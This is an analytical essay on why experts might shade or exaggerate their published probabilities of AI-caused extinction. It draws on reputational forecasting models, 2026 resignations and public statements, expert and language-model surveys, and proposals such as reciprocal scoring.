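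For exaggeration to signal ability, something must also limit it. The managers in Prendergast and Stole's model care about revenue as well as reputation, and investing too much or too little reduces revenue. Ottaviani and Sørensen say this is why the audience in that model can work out everything the managers know. An expert who only makes statements faces no such loss, so a weak expert can name an extreme number as easily as an able one, and once enough weak experts do so, extreme numbers are no longer a sign of ability.

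Experts' statements can still be informative even then. In the two-outcome example, suppose experts know whether they are good, and the guessers say "yes" 42% of the time, as often as good experts do. An expert's reputation then stays at 0.50 whether they say "yes" or "no", so good experts lose nothing by being honest. If good experts are honest, an audience that hears "yes" should raise its probability of the event from 40% to 63%. This equilibrium is fragile, because good experts would lose nothing by lying either.

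### Advice that decides whether anyone checks it

Experts can sometimes influence whether anyone finds out they were wrong. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, give the example of an adviser who warns an investor against a start-up. If the start-up never gets funding, nobody will learn whether it would have made money. Similarly, a journal referee who recommends rejecting a paper can keep it obscure, and a film critic can keep people away from a good film by an unknown director with a bad review.

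In the simplest version of their model, the audience learns the truth only if it still thinks the good outcome is likely enough after hearing the expert. Suppose the event in the two-outcome example is that a film is good. The table shows when a critic who doesn't know their own ability will be honest.

| When the audience learns whether the film is good | Priors at which critics are honest |
|---|---|
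| Always | 30% to 70% |
| Only if the critic recommends it | 50% to 70% |
| Never | Exactly 50% |

If the public gives a film a 40% chance of being good, a critic with a favourable signal will think it has a 61% chance. The critic will still pan it, because recommending it would lead to a test of its quality and leave the critic with an average reputation of 0.46, compared with 0.54 if a bad review prevents the test. Camara and Dupuis call this a barrier to entry, because critics who protect their reputations favour established names and reinforce the public's doubts about newcomers.

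A better reputation can make an expert less honest, which Camara and Dupuis call the "guru effect". Suppose people initially think a film has a 40% chance of being good, and will see it if they think the chance is at least 25%. If a critic's signals are right 65% of the time on average, a bad review lowers the public's estimate only to 26%. People still see the film and learn whether it is good, so the critic has to be honest. If the critic's signals are right 70% of the time, a bad review lowers the estimate to 22% and nobody goes, so the more respected critic can lie without being found out.

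A rival can restore honesty. If a second critic of the same quality is honest and publishes at the same time, a lone bad review no longer keeps people away, because the rival's good review cancels it out. For a critic with a favourable signal, the average reputation from panning the film then falls from 0.54 to 0.42, below the 0.46 from recommending it. But a rival can also make a critic more willing to lie if the critic expects the rival's review to be negative, because two bad reviews might keep people away when one would not.

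Camara and Dupuis also studied experts who know their own ability. In the most informative equilibrium, good experts report honestly at every prior, while bad ones sometimes suppress signals that contradict what the audience expects. Unobserved outcomes therefore harm communication most when experts cannot tell good evidence from bad.

A warning that a technology is dangerous can prevent its own test, because if people heed it and stop, they will never learn whether the technology was safe. Suppose the audience thinks the technology is 60% likely to be dangerous and will stop if the expert agrees. An expert whose signal suggests that it is safe ends up with an average reputation of 0.46 by saying so and 0.54 by warning against it. Warning an audience that is already worried can therefore be the less risky choice for an expert's career.

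### Outcomes that only survivors can see

Extinction is an unusual outcome because it would leave no one to judge the forecasts, so people can judge them only if extinction has not happened. Suppose the experts in the two-outcome example forecast whether humanity will die out, and their forecasts don't affect the outcome. Survivors would give an expert who said "no" a reputation of 0.64 and one who said "yes" a reputation of 0.17.

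An expert's real belief does not affect this comparison. Even someone who is 99% sure of extinction is better off saying "no", because reputation matters only in the 1% of cases where humanity survives. Counting extinction as a reputation of zero does not change the choice, because it reduces the expected reward for both statements by the same proportion.

Experts therefore have less reason to be honest when survivors will judge them than when nobody will ever learn the outcome. If nobody could learn the outcome, an audience that thought extinction 90% likely would at least reward experts for saying "yes". Once the danger had passed, the same audience would favour those who had said "no", however reasonable the fear had been. An ignored warning of extinction can never earn an expert credit, because either nobody is left to give it or the warning looks mistaken.

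How much this matters depends on when experts are rewarded. Someone who warns about extinction by 2100 will spend most of their career among people who don't yet know the outcome, so those people's beliefs probably matter more than what survivors will think later. If those people already fear extinction, they would tend to reward higher probabilities than survivors would. Survivors' opinions matter more when the date is only a few years away, because the expert will still be working when it passes.

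The problem also applies less to catastrophes that people could survive. A p(doom) often covers outcomes comparable to extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, and some of these would leave people alive to see who had been right. They might have little interest in rewarding good forecasters, but an expert who was right could still expect some people to know it.

### Stating a probability

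Experts on AI risk usually give a probability instead of saying "yes" or "no". This lets them express more, but it doesn't make them honest if they care only about their reputation. When nobody will learn the outcome, publishing a given number gives any expert the same reputation, so they all prefer to publish the same number.

To see which number that is, suppose signals in the two-outcome example can vary in strength, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models. Good experts have an 80% chance of receiving an informative signal and otherwise receive noise. Other experts receive only noise. The prior is again 40%, and the audience expects experts to publish what they believe.

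| Published probability | Signal the audience infers | Reputation if the outcome stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | Strongest possible "yes" | 0.46 |
| 50% | Moderate "yes" | 0.48 |
| 40% | Neutral | 0.50 |
| 31% | Moderate "no" | 0.52 |
| 22% | Strongest possible "no" | 0.54 |

The most rewarding number to publish is 22%, well below the prior of 40%. In the growth example, an audience that will never see the outcome is most impressed by a signal at the prior, because signals far from it on either side suggest noise. Here the event either happens or does not, and good experts' signals tend to point toward the likelier result. A trusting audience therefore rewards experts for being more confident than it is in the result it already thinks likelier. Once the audience realises that everyone publishes 22%, it will learn nothing from that number and keep its estimate of 40%. It would learn just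 as little from an expert who published the prior.

The rewards are more lopsided for an event that most people consider unlikely. With a prior of 10%, an honest forecaster publishes 21% after the strongest "yes" signal and about 5% after the strongest "no" signal. If the outcome stays hidden, publishing 21% earns a reputation of 0.26 and publishing 5% earns 0.62.

Humanity's survival may do little to discredit an expert who gave extinction a modest probability. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe work by the statisticians Bayarri and DeGroot in which a decision maker gives each expert a weight, then adjusts it based on the probability the expert had given the actual outcome. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and put the chance of extinction at 1% and 20%. If humanity survives, their weights become 55% and 45%. If the second expert had said 90%, that expert's weight would fall to 9%.

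A different audience could judge the 20% forecast much more harshly. If it thinks experts start from a shared prior of 10% and add private evidence, it will infer that someone who published 21% had the strongest possible "yes" signal. Survival would show that the signal was wrong, and the expert's reputation would fall from 0.50 to 0.17. The audience would blame the expert's evidence, even though the expert had given survival a 79% chance. For an event without precedent, experts probably disagree more because they reason differently than because they have private evidence, so the milder judgement seems more appropriate.

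Paying experts for accuracy would not encourage honest forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect a penalty if it happened. If humanity survived, a squared-error penalty would be zero for a forecast of 0% and larger for higher forecasts. Every expert would therefore do best to publish 0%.

### Experts who want more than a good reputation

Experts who dislike lying may be honest even if nobody can check them. An expert with a "yes" signal who reports it to a trusting audience gives up only 0.08 of reputation when the prior is 40%, but 0.36 when it is 10%. So experts need a much stronger dislike of lying to stay honest when the audience already thinks "yes" is very unlikely.

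In Meloso and colleagues' laboratory experiment, a large share of reports were truthful even when honesty was not in the reporter's interest. The audience always learned the outcome, though, and people might behave differently if it did not. Suppose that a third of the experts in the two-outcome example are always honest and the rest always say "no". An audience that knows this should raise its probability of the event from 40% to 61% after hearing "yes", because only honest experts ever say it, but should lower it only to 36% after hearing "no". Readers should then give more weight to the statement that damages an expert's reputation.

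Having some honest experts also weakens the others' temptation to lie. Since many of those who say "no" are now known to be ignoring their evidence, an expert who says "no" gets a reputation of only 0.51, compared with 0.46 for one who says "yes". The advantage of lying falls from 0.08 to 0.05.

Unpopular statements deserve this extra trust only if experts have nothing else to gain from them. Some experts want to influence what people do, which can give them a reason to misreport their beliefs even if they don't care about their reputations. Suppose a government will restrict AI development if it believes the risk of extinction is at least 25%. An expert who believes the risk is 15%, but thinks even a 10% risk justifies restrictions, has a reason to publish 25%. An expert who believes the risk is 30%, but whose company would lose money from restrictions, has a reason to publish 20%.

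An expert who wants to influence the government's decision still does best to give it an accurate number if they share its goals and agree that 25% is the right threshold. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to an earlier model by Crawford and Sobel in which experts can convey some information if their interests are close enough to those of the person they advise. Nobody has to observe the outcome for this to work, but the government has to know which experts share its goals. Researchers can recognise a partisan growth forecaster by years of errors in the same direction, but they have no such record for forecasts of extinction.

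## Do experts shade or exaggerate their probabilities of AI extinction?

Experts' public estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe run from almost zero to more than 99%. People have suggested motives for stating high, low and middling figures, but nobody has shown that any group of experts shades or exaggerates. Much of the spread arises because experts mean different things by "doom", attach different deadlines to it, and start from different beliefs about how quickly the world can change. Researchers could look for shading and exaggeration without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, but they have hardly begun.

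### What the numbers refer to

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gathers estimates from several well-known people, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two more, but few of the estimates are for the same question.

| Expert | Stated chance | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe |
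| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction, with no deadline |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | The death of all humans within ten years |
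| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Less than 0.01% | Existential catastrophe |

*Does AI pose an existential risk?*, in The Conversation, gives Hinton's deadline, which other reports often leave out. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years would mean about a 54% chance by 2100, while a 10% chance by 2100 would mean about a 1.4% chance in the next ten years. Two experts who both say "10%" can therefore differ by a factor of seven on the risk over the next ten years if they have different deadlines in mind.

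An extinction probability also depends on the conditions attached to it. If Williams thought there was an even chance that regulation or a slowdown would happen and remove the danger, the overall figure would be 35% instead of 70%.

One person can also give different probabilities for different outcomes. In 2023, Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making AI systems pursue their makers' goals, put the chance of human extinction at about 20% and the chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%. Some outlets reported the 50%, while Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) led with his figure for an AI takeover in which many or most people die. A reader who saw both might have thought Christiano was adjusting his number to suit the audience.

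### A resignation in September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and explained why on the social network X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

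Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also stressed that current models posed little risk, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had already given the figure of 10–20% when he left Google in 2023. But Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks growing public hostility to data centres had made people more receptive.

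Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for a communications gaffe or fear marketing, since Anthropic was about to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Outside the industry, people increasingly took it as a safety warning. Axios explains that a 10% estimate can be a laboratory's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of disaster. The writer Cal Newport read the number as that kind of risk and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. A Pentagon official quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* thought people had got caught up in a "doom loop".

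Each reading depends on a different guess about how the number relates to Hubinger's belief. Those who call it a gaffe assume that he was honest and that employees in his position usually say less than they think. Those who call it marketing assume partisan bias, in which the speaker cares about what the audience does next. Those who heard it as an alarm took the number at face value.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that journalists and the public are wrong to treat a senior researcher's figure as an expert estimate, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly argues that the number rests on the speaker's reputation rather than on data. If so, the audience is judging the expert and the forecast by the same evidence, and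 reputational models predict distorted forecasts under those conditions.

### Motives for a high figure

A high probability of extinction can bring a forecaster attention. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that people often make predictions to get attention, and that a forecaster can gain a reputation without being right. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did so by heavily advertising his successes. Attention is a poor explanation for Hubinger's number, since higher ones were already in circulation.

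Funding is another possible motive to exaggerate. AI safety organisations depend on donors who take the danger seriously, so a researcher who concluded that it was negligible would be arguing against their own job. Defenders reply that people with these skills could earn more elsewhere, so they are unlikely to have chosen the field for money. But someone who joined sincerely could still find it awkward to lower their estimate ten years later.

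In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to signal commitment. They also describe an unintentional bias, which arises because people who already believe that AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

Some people in the worried camp don't reward such signals. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, complains about people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" and argues that even a 5% chance would justify shutting down the whole field.

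When readers discount what experts say, an expert has reason to exaggerate mainly if he or she thinks readers need a lot of persuading. Suppose a reader starts at 1% and moves only halfway toward whatever an expert says. An expert who believes 20%, and wants the reader to believe it too, would have to say 39%. If the expert only needs the reader to reach 5%, saying 9% is enough, and the honest 20% is more than enough.

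The most common accusation in 2026 was that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt", but Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, says that it could be sincere and still help to sell AI. Customers may conclude that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also do their routine work.

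There are two main replies to the claim that talk of extinction is marketing. The State of AI concedes that such talk has been good for Anthropic, but says that no underwriter would want the company's head of alignment to announce, just before a share sale, that it had no plan. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the machine learning researcher David Krueger said that these concerns go back decades, to before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, though he allowed that their chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Krueger's point rules out marketing as the origin of the idea, but a company could still have found the idea useful. It could also promote the idea without asking employees to misstate their beliefs, by letting the most worried ones speak.

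### Motives for a low figure

AI companies also have reasons to play down the danger, because alarm could bring regulation or drive away customers. Yet their leaders' public estimates are higher than this incentive would suggest. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% but continue to develop AI at full speed.

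AI leaders' decision to keep building the technology is weak evidence about what they believe, although some people see it as a sign that they do not believe their own numbers. A chief executive who sincerely put the risk at 25% might still build the technology if they thought the risk would be 30% with a less careful rival in front. Stanciuc describes this kind of reasoning as a trap in which everyone believes in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone.

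Experts outside the companies may worry about respectability, because a scientist who calls a risk "low, but high enough to take seriously" sounds sober, while one who calls it probable can sound alarmist. Lichtenberg writes that for years people did not consider it safe to say in politics that AI could cause extinction. People who say it are still criticized. The engineer Bryan Cantrill, for example, called it irresponsible for technologists to spread such fear.

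There is a little first-hand testimony of shading. One forecaster in the AI-risk community recalled giving lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of transformative AI when talking to people who might find high ones off-putting. The forecaster did so unintentionally and noticed only after two such conversations. The same person felt uneasy about entering 65% in a survey, expecting respected colleagues to enter 10%, but entered it anyway. This is one person's memory, and it concerns when AI will arrive rather than whether it will cause extinction, but it suggests that people can shade their probabilities without meaning to mislead.

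Fear of ridicule cannot explain every low estimate. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, have made concern about extinction more respectable, yet three of the five experts whom The Conversation asked said that AI was not an existential risk. The researcher Gary Marcus takes AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, but told a journalist that he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Someone who sincerely held either of these views would give a low probability of extinction.

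### Motives for a figure in the middle

An expert who puts the chance of AI extinction at 5% or 10% can justify concern while still sounding reasonable, and humanity's survival would barely discredit the estimate. Such a figure may also be a polite way to say "I can't rule it out". Some critics therefore find the popularity of 5% suspicious. With so much uncertainty, they would expect honest estimates of one in a thousand or one in a million to be common too.

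The innocent explanation is that people with only a vague belief tend to round it to a familiar number. Hinton said much the same in August 2026, when he repeated his 10–20% estimate on CNN but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". In a BBC interview he called 10% "not unreasonable", according to Harford. An expert who calls the number a guess is not claiming to have much private information, though journalists may report the number without that caveat.

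### Why motives are weak evidence

A critic can find an unflattering explanation for any estimate. The critic can say that someone who gives 50% wants status among people worried about AI, that someone who gives 0.1% has a product to protect, and that someone who gives 10% is too timid to take a side. The critic can say the same things about experts on nuclear war or climate change. Because these explanations can fit any estimate, they don't help us decide which estimates are distorted.

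An explanation based on motive is useful when it predicts a difference between groups. Laster and colleagues' model of economic forecasters, for example, predicted that those with the most to gain from publicity would make the forecasts furthest from the consensus. If AI researchers exaggerate the risk of extinction as marketing, those who own shares in their employer should state higher probabilities than similar researchers who don't. If they understate the risk to protect commercial interests, the shareholders should state lower probabilities.

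Giving up something valuable enough can also distinguish sincere speakers from others. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably received their shares.

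Suppose half of the people who publish such warnings believe them and half are exaggerating. If 10% of the believers would give up shares to make the point, but only 1% of the exaggerators would, then someone who does so is 91% likely to be sincere. Giving up shares is evidence of sincerity because it is easier for someone who thinks the company may help to end the world. Fame could make up for some of the lost money, but Coxon could hardly have counted on 100 million views when the most similar posts had drawn a few million at most.

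We can't judge Coxon's accuracy from the decision to give up the shares, because someone with strong convictions and bad evidence would give them up as readily as someone with good evidence. Fortune (2026) praised the decision but found Coxon's post light on detail, so readers have little to check.

Resignations also over-represent extreme views. Suppose 1,000 employees honestly estimate the risk, with an average of 5%, and only the 20 whose estimates exceed 50% resign. A journalist who interviewed only those 20 would hear figures more than ten times the average, even though none of them exaggerated.

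Colleagues who speak up after the first one add less evidence than they would if they had spoken independently. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account. They may have held the same view all along and felt freer to say so once someone else had. But people can also follow one another in a cascade, which Lichtenberg warns can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one.

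### Hinton's two figures

In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. His independent impression was that the risk was over 50%. After taking other people's views into account, he put it at 10–20%.

This is a large move toward the crowd, but it could be honest deference instead of herding, depending on how much weight Hinton's own view deserved.

Suppose Hinton's own estimate was 50%, and he took other experts to believe 5%, the median in a large survey of AI researchers. A simple weighted average of the two is 15% if his own estimate gets 22% of the weight. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, which is more sensitive to differences between small probabilities, gives 15% if his own estimate gets 41%. Both weights would be high if Hinton regarded himself as one of thousands of experts who had all studied the question equally well.

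Experts who lower their probabilities of AI extinction out of deference to other experts might go too low if those others have not studied the risk. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Hinton might reasonably have deferred less to such people.

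Hinton published both numbers, which is evidence that he wasn't trying to hide his real opinion. Someone who shades to avoid looking foolish would normally keep the 50% private. This evidence is not conclusive, because giving two figures could also let a speaker satisfy two audiences. But a reader who has both can recover Hinton's private view, which shading makes difficult.

Experts who adjust their probabilities toward their peers' views can mislead people who see only the adjusted figures. Suppose five experts independently arrive at 50%, 20%, 5%, 5% and 0%. If each moves halfway toward the group's average of 16%, they publish 33%, 18%, 10.5%, 10.5% and 8%. The average is unchanged, but the range has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 25, and nobody seems to think the danger is negligible. An outsider who treated these as five independent opinions would see much more agreement than exists.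 A sixth expert who deferred to them would count some of the same opinions twice.

An expert who honestly defers to colleagues can also pass on their distortions. If most of Hinton's colleagues had shaded their estimates downward to seem respectable, his adjusted figure would be too low even though he was sincere.

### What surveys have found

The largest survey of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, collected 1,321 answers to a general question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. More recent polls with similar wording have produced very different results.

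| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Adapted from the researchers' question | Between 40% and 60% |
| 241 AI language models, November 2026 | The researchers' question, word for word | 10% |

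The differences reflect who answered at least as much as what they were asked. The organisers of the February 2026 meeting invited leaders in existential risk, most of whom had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to. Even so, their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, which is hard to reconcile with strong pressure to give one approved number. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so part of the 25% reflects outcomes other than extinction.

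*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the high Harvard figure partly to self-selection. The organisers also added a remark about "unimpeded" AI development to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in. AI had also advanced in the two years since the researchers' survey.

Wording made less difference when the researchers' survey tested it directly. Three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5%, and the other produced 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Critics still doubt the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* points to its links with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply.

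Experts' answers may also depend on who asks. Around 2021, two surveys asked overlapping groups of people who worked on long-term AI risk for anonymous estimates. A member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for its pessimism, ran one and got a median of 30% for the risk from AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. The figure in the other survey was 10%, even though it also counted deliberate misuse of AI, which should have made it higher.

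MIRI staff made up a larger share of the first sample than of the second, but the first sample's median was still 26% after excluding them and respondents who did not name an employer. Some respondents may have shifted their answers toward what they knew the organiser believed. The answer format could also have contributed. The first survey let people write any number, while the second offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%. People who treat such a list as a guide to what is normal would give lower answers.

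The MIRI researcher had expected anonymous estimates to be higher than public ones, reasoning that people fear looking alarmist. As expected, the survey's result was higher than most of about 15 earlier estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures, so anonymity alone does not reliably raise the number. Because people were not randomly assigned to answer by name or anonymously, the comparison can't separate the effect of anonymity from other differences between the estimates.

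Language models' answers are a warning against reading too much into agreement, because the models agree closely even though they have no careers to protect. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect human writing in their training data, including published polls, and choices developers made when aligning them. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

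Counting the models as 241 independent opinions would therefore be a mistake. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher on average. Kauk warns that people who consult the models may conclude that experts agree when they don't. If experts then start to treat 10% as the normal answer, their own estimates could cluster around it, and later models would learn from those estimates.

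### Disagreement that may need no strategy

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, debated and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31.

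| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in most economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

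The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates. Those estimates moved only slightly, and some of the movement had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk.

Both groups expected very capable AI this century but differed about what would follow. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried experts started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. These starting points work like different priors.

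People with different priors can still disagree when they agree on the evidence. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% to odds of about 1 to 832. Suppose both groups see a demonstration of dangerous AI behaviour that they agree is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by ten, which moves the worried experts from 20% to 71% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1.2%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though everyone has responded honestly and correctly.

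One of the study's best questions for bringing the groups together was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

The sceptics' longer-term answers make it less plausible that they shaded their probabilities strategically. A person who wanted to seem respectable by dismissing the danger would have little reason to volunteer a 30% chance of severe harm within 1,000 years. Some sceptics also said they considered a 1% risk high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death.

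Still, the study does not rule out that participants reported their probabilities strategically. They knew which side they were on and may not have wanted to be seen giving way. In Prendergast and Stole's model, people who repeatedly estimate the same unknown quantity can become stubborn to protect their reputations. The researchers published quotations without participants' names, which would reduce any concern about how the public saw them, but not about how the group did.

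The gap is also large partly because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried experts. A random sample of AI researchers would probably have been less divided.

One finding relevant to Hinton's case is that, for both groups, whether participants' peers changed their minds by 2030 was among the most informative indicators of whether the participants would change their own. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mainly take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they acknowledge that social pressure could produce the same answer and that they could not separate the two.

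### Tests that researchers could run

Tests of whether economists shade or exaggerate their forecasts rely on forecast errors, which nobody can measure for extinction. An expert's distance from the average forecast does not show that the expert is exaggerating, because an honest expert with an unusual prior would also be far from the average. Researchers also cannot study AI experts' careers as they have studied analysts' careers, because they would need to know who was accurate to tell whether employers reward accuracy or boldness.

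Researchers could instead run experiments that vary the audience or what experts know about one another, and see whether the answers change. The table shows what several explanations predict for a person answering questions about extinction.

| Explanation | Anonymous answers, compared with named ones | Effect of first showing people a high group median |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of seeming a crank | Higher | Raises named answers more than anonymous ones |
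| Wish for standing among worried colleagues | Lower | Raises named answers more than anonymous ones |
| Honest deference to others | The same | Raises both equally |
| Strongly held differences in priors | The same | Changes neither much |

For the first comparison, a survey's organizers could randomly assign experts to two groups, telling one that their names will appear beside their answers and promising the other anonymity. Kauk reports that the 2023 researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, the survey would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,100 in each group, more in total than the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023.

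The experiment would work best with experts who have never stated a figure in public. Many economists answer anonymous surveys with the forecast they have already published, and an expert known for saying 10% would probably do the same. Opposing motives could also cancel out. If half of the respondents shade upward to suit worried colleagues and half shade downward by the same amount to suit sceptical ones, the averages would match even though every respondent had shaded their answer. Researchers would have to ask beforehand whose opinion matters to each respondent and analyse each group separately.

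For the second comparison, researchers could show some respondents the 5% median from the 2023 survey, others the 25% from the February 2026 meeting, and a third group nothing. Both figures are real, so the experiment would not require deception. A shift among anonymous respondents would suggest that they were deferring to others or simply anchoring on the last number they saw. If named respondents shifted more, reputation would be the likelier reason for the difference. Asking for both an independent impression and an adjusted figure, as Hinton gave, would help show which of the two moves.

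Researchers could also follow experts who change jobs. If employers keep experts quiet about the risks, their estimates should rise after they leave. According to Lichtenberg, Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, though Harford notes that Hinton also cited his age.

Christiano's case points in the other direction. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he then saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Joining the board evidently did not stop him from voicing concern, but this is weak evidence about shading, because he gave no number to compare with those from 2023 and AI had changed enormously in between.

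A proper test would require asking people the same question every few months and comparing those who changed jobs with colleagues who stayed, so that news about AI affected both groups alike. The job changes would also have to be unrelated to anyone's opinion of the risk, such as those after a company closes a whole department. Resignations like Coxon's are the least suitable, because growing worry about the risk may have caused them.

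## Can honesty be rewarded when no outcome will arrive?

Knowing that experts distort their extinction estimates would not stop the distortion, so researchers have looked for ways to reward honest forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Some would pay forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and others would judge experts on related questions that will be settled within a few years. Both methods give experts a reason to think carefully, but the first can also give them a new reason to herd because it rewards agreement.

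### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasts on questions that nobody can settle soon enough, or at all. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. A forecaster who expects the others to aim for accuracy should therefore aim for it too.

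But forecasters could also agree on a worse answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them give one of these answers, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. The well-researched answer is the only stable one if one of the three always does the serious modelling, the others know this, and everyone who does it expects to arrive at the same number.

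Forecasters with different private information will not expect that. In the growth example, the forecaster with a 4% signal expects growth of 3%, and so expects the other team's signals to average 3%. If the other team is honest, its forecasts should average about 2.5%, which makes 2.5% the best answer. If the other team reasons the same way, the best answer drops to 2.25%, and so on toward the prior. Forecasters who want to look talented also move toward the prior, but here the payment rule alone is enough to cause it. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen, who found in 2014 that rewards for matching elicit the information that forecasters share.

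Karger and colleagues' own model avoids this because it assumes that forecasters care at least a little about the truth and that the public has no useful prior. Suppose instead that there is an informative prior. A forecaster loses α for each unit of squared distance from the outcome and π for each unit of squared distance from the other team's average. If w is the honest weight on the signal, the equilibrium weight is

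αw / (α + π(1 − w))

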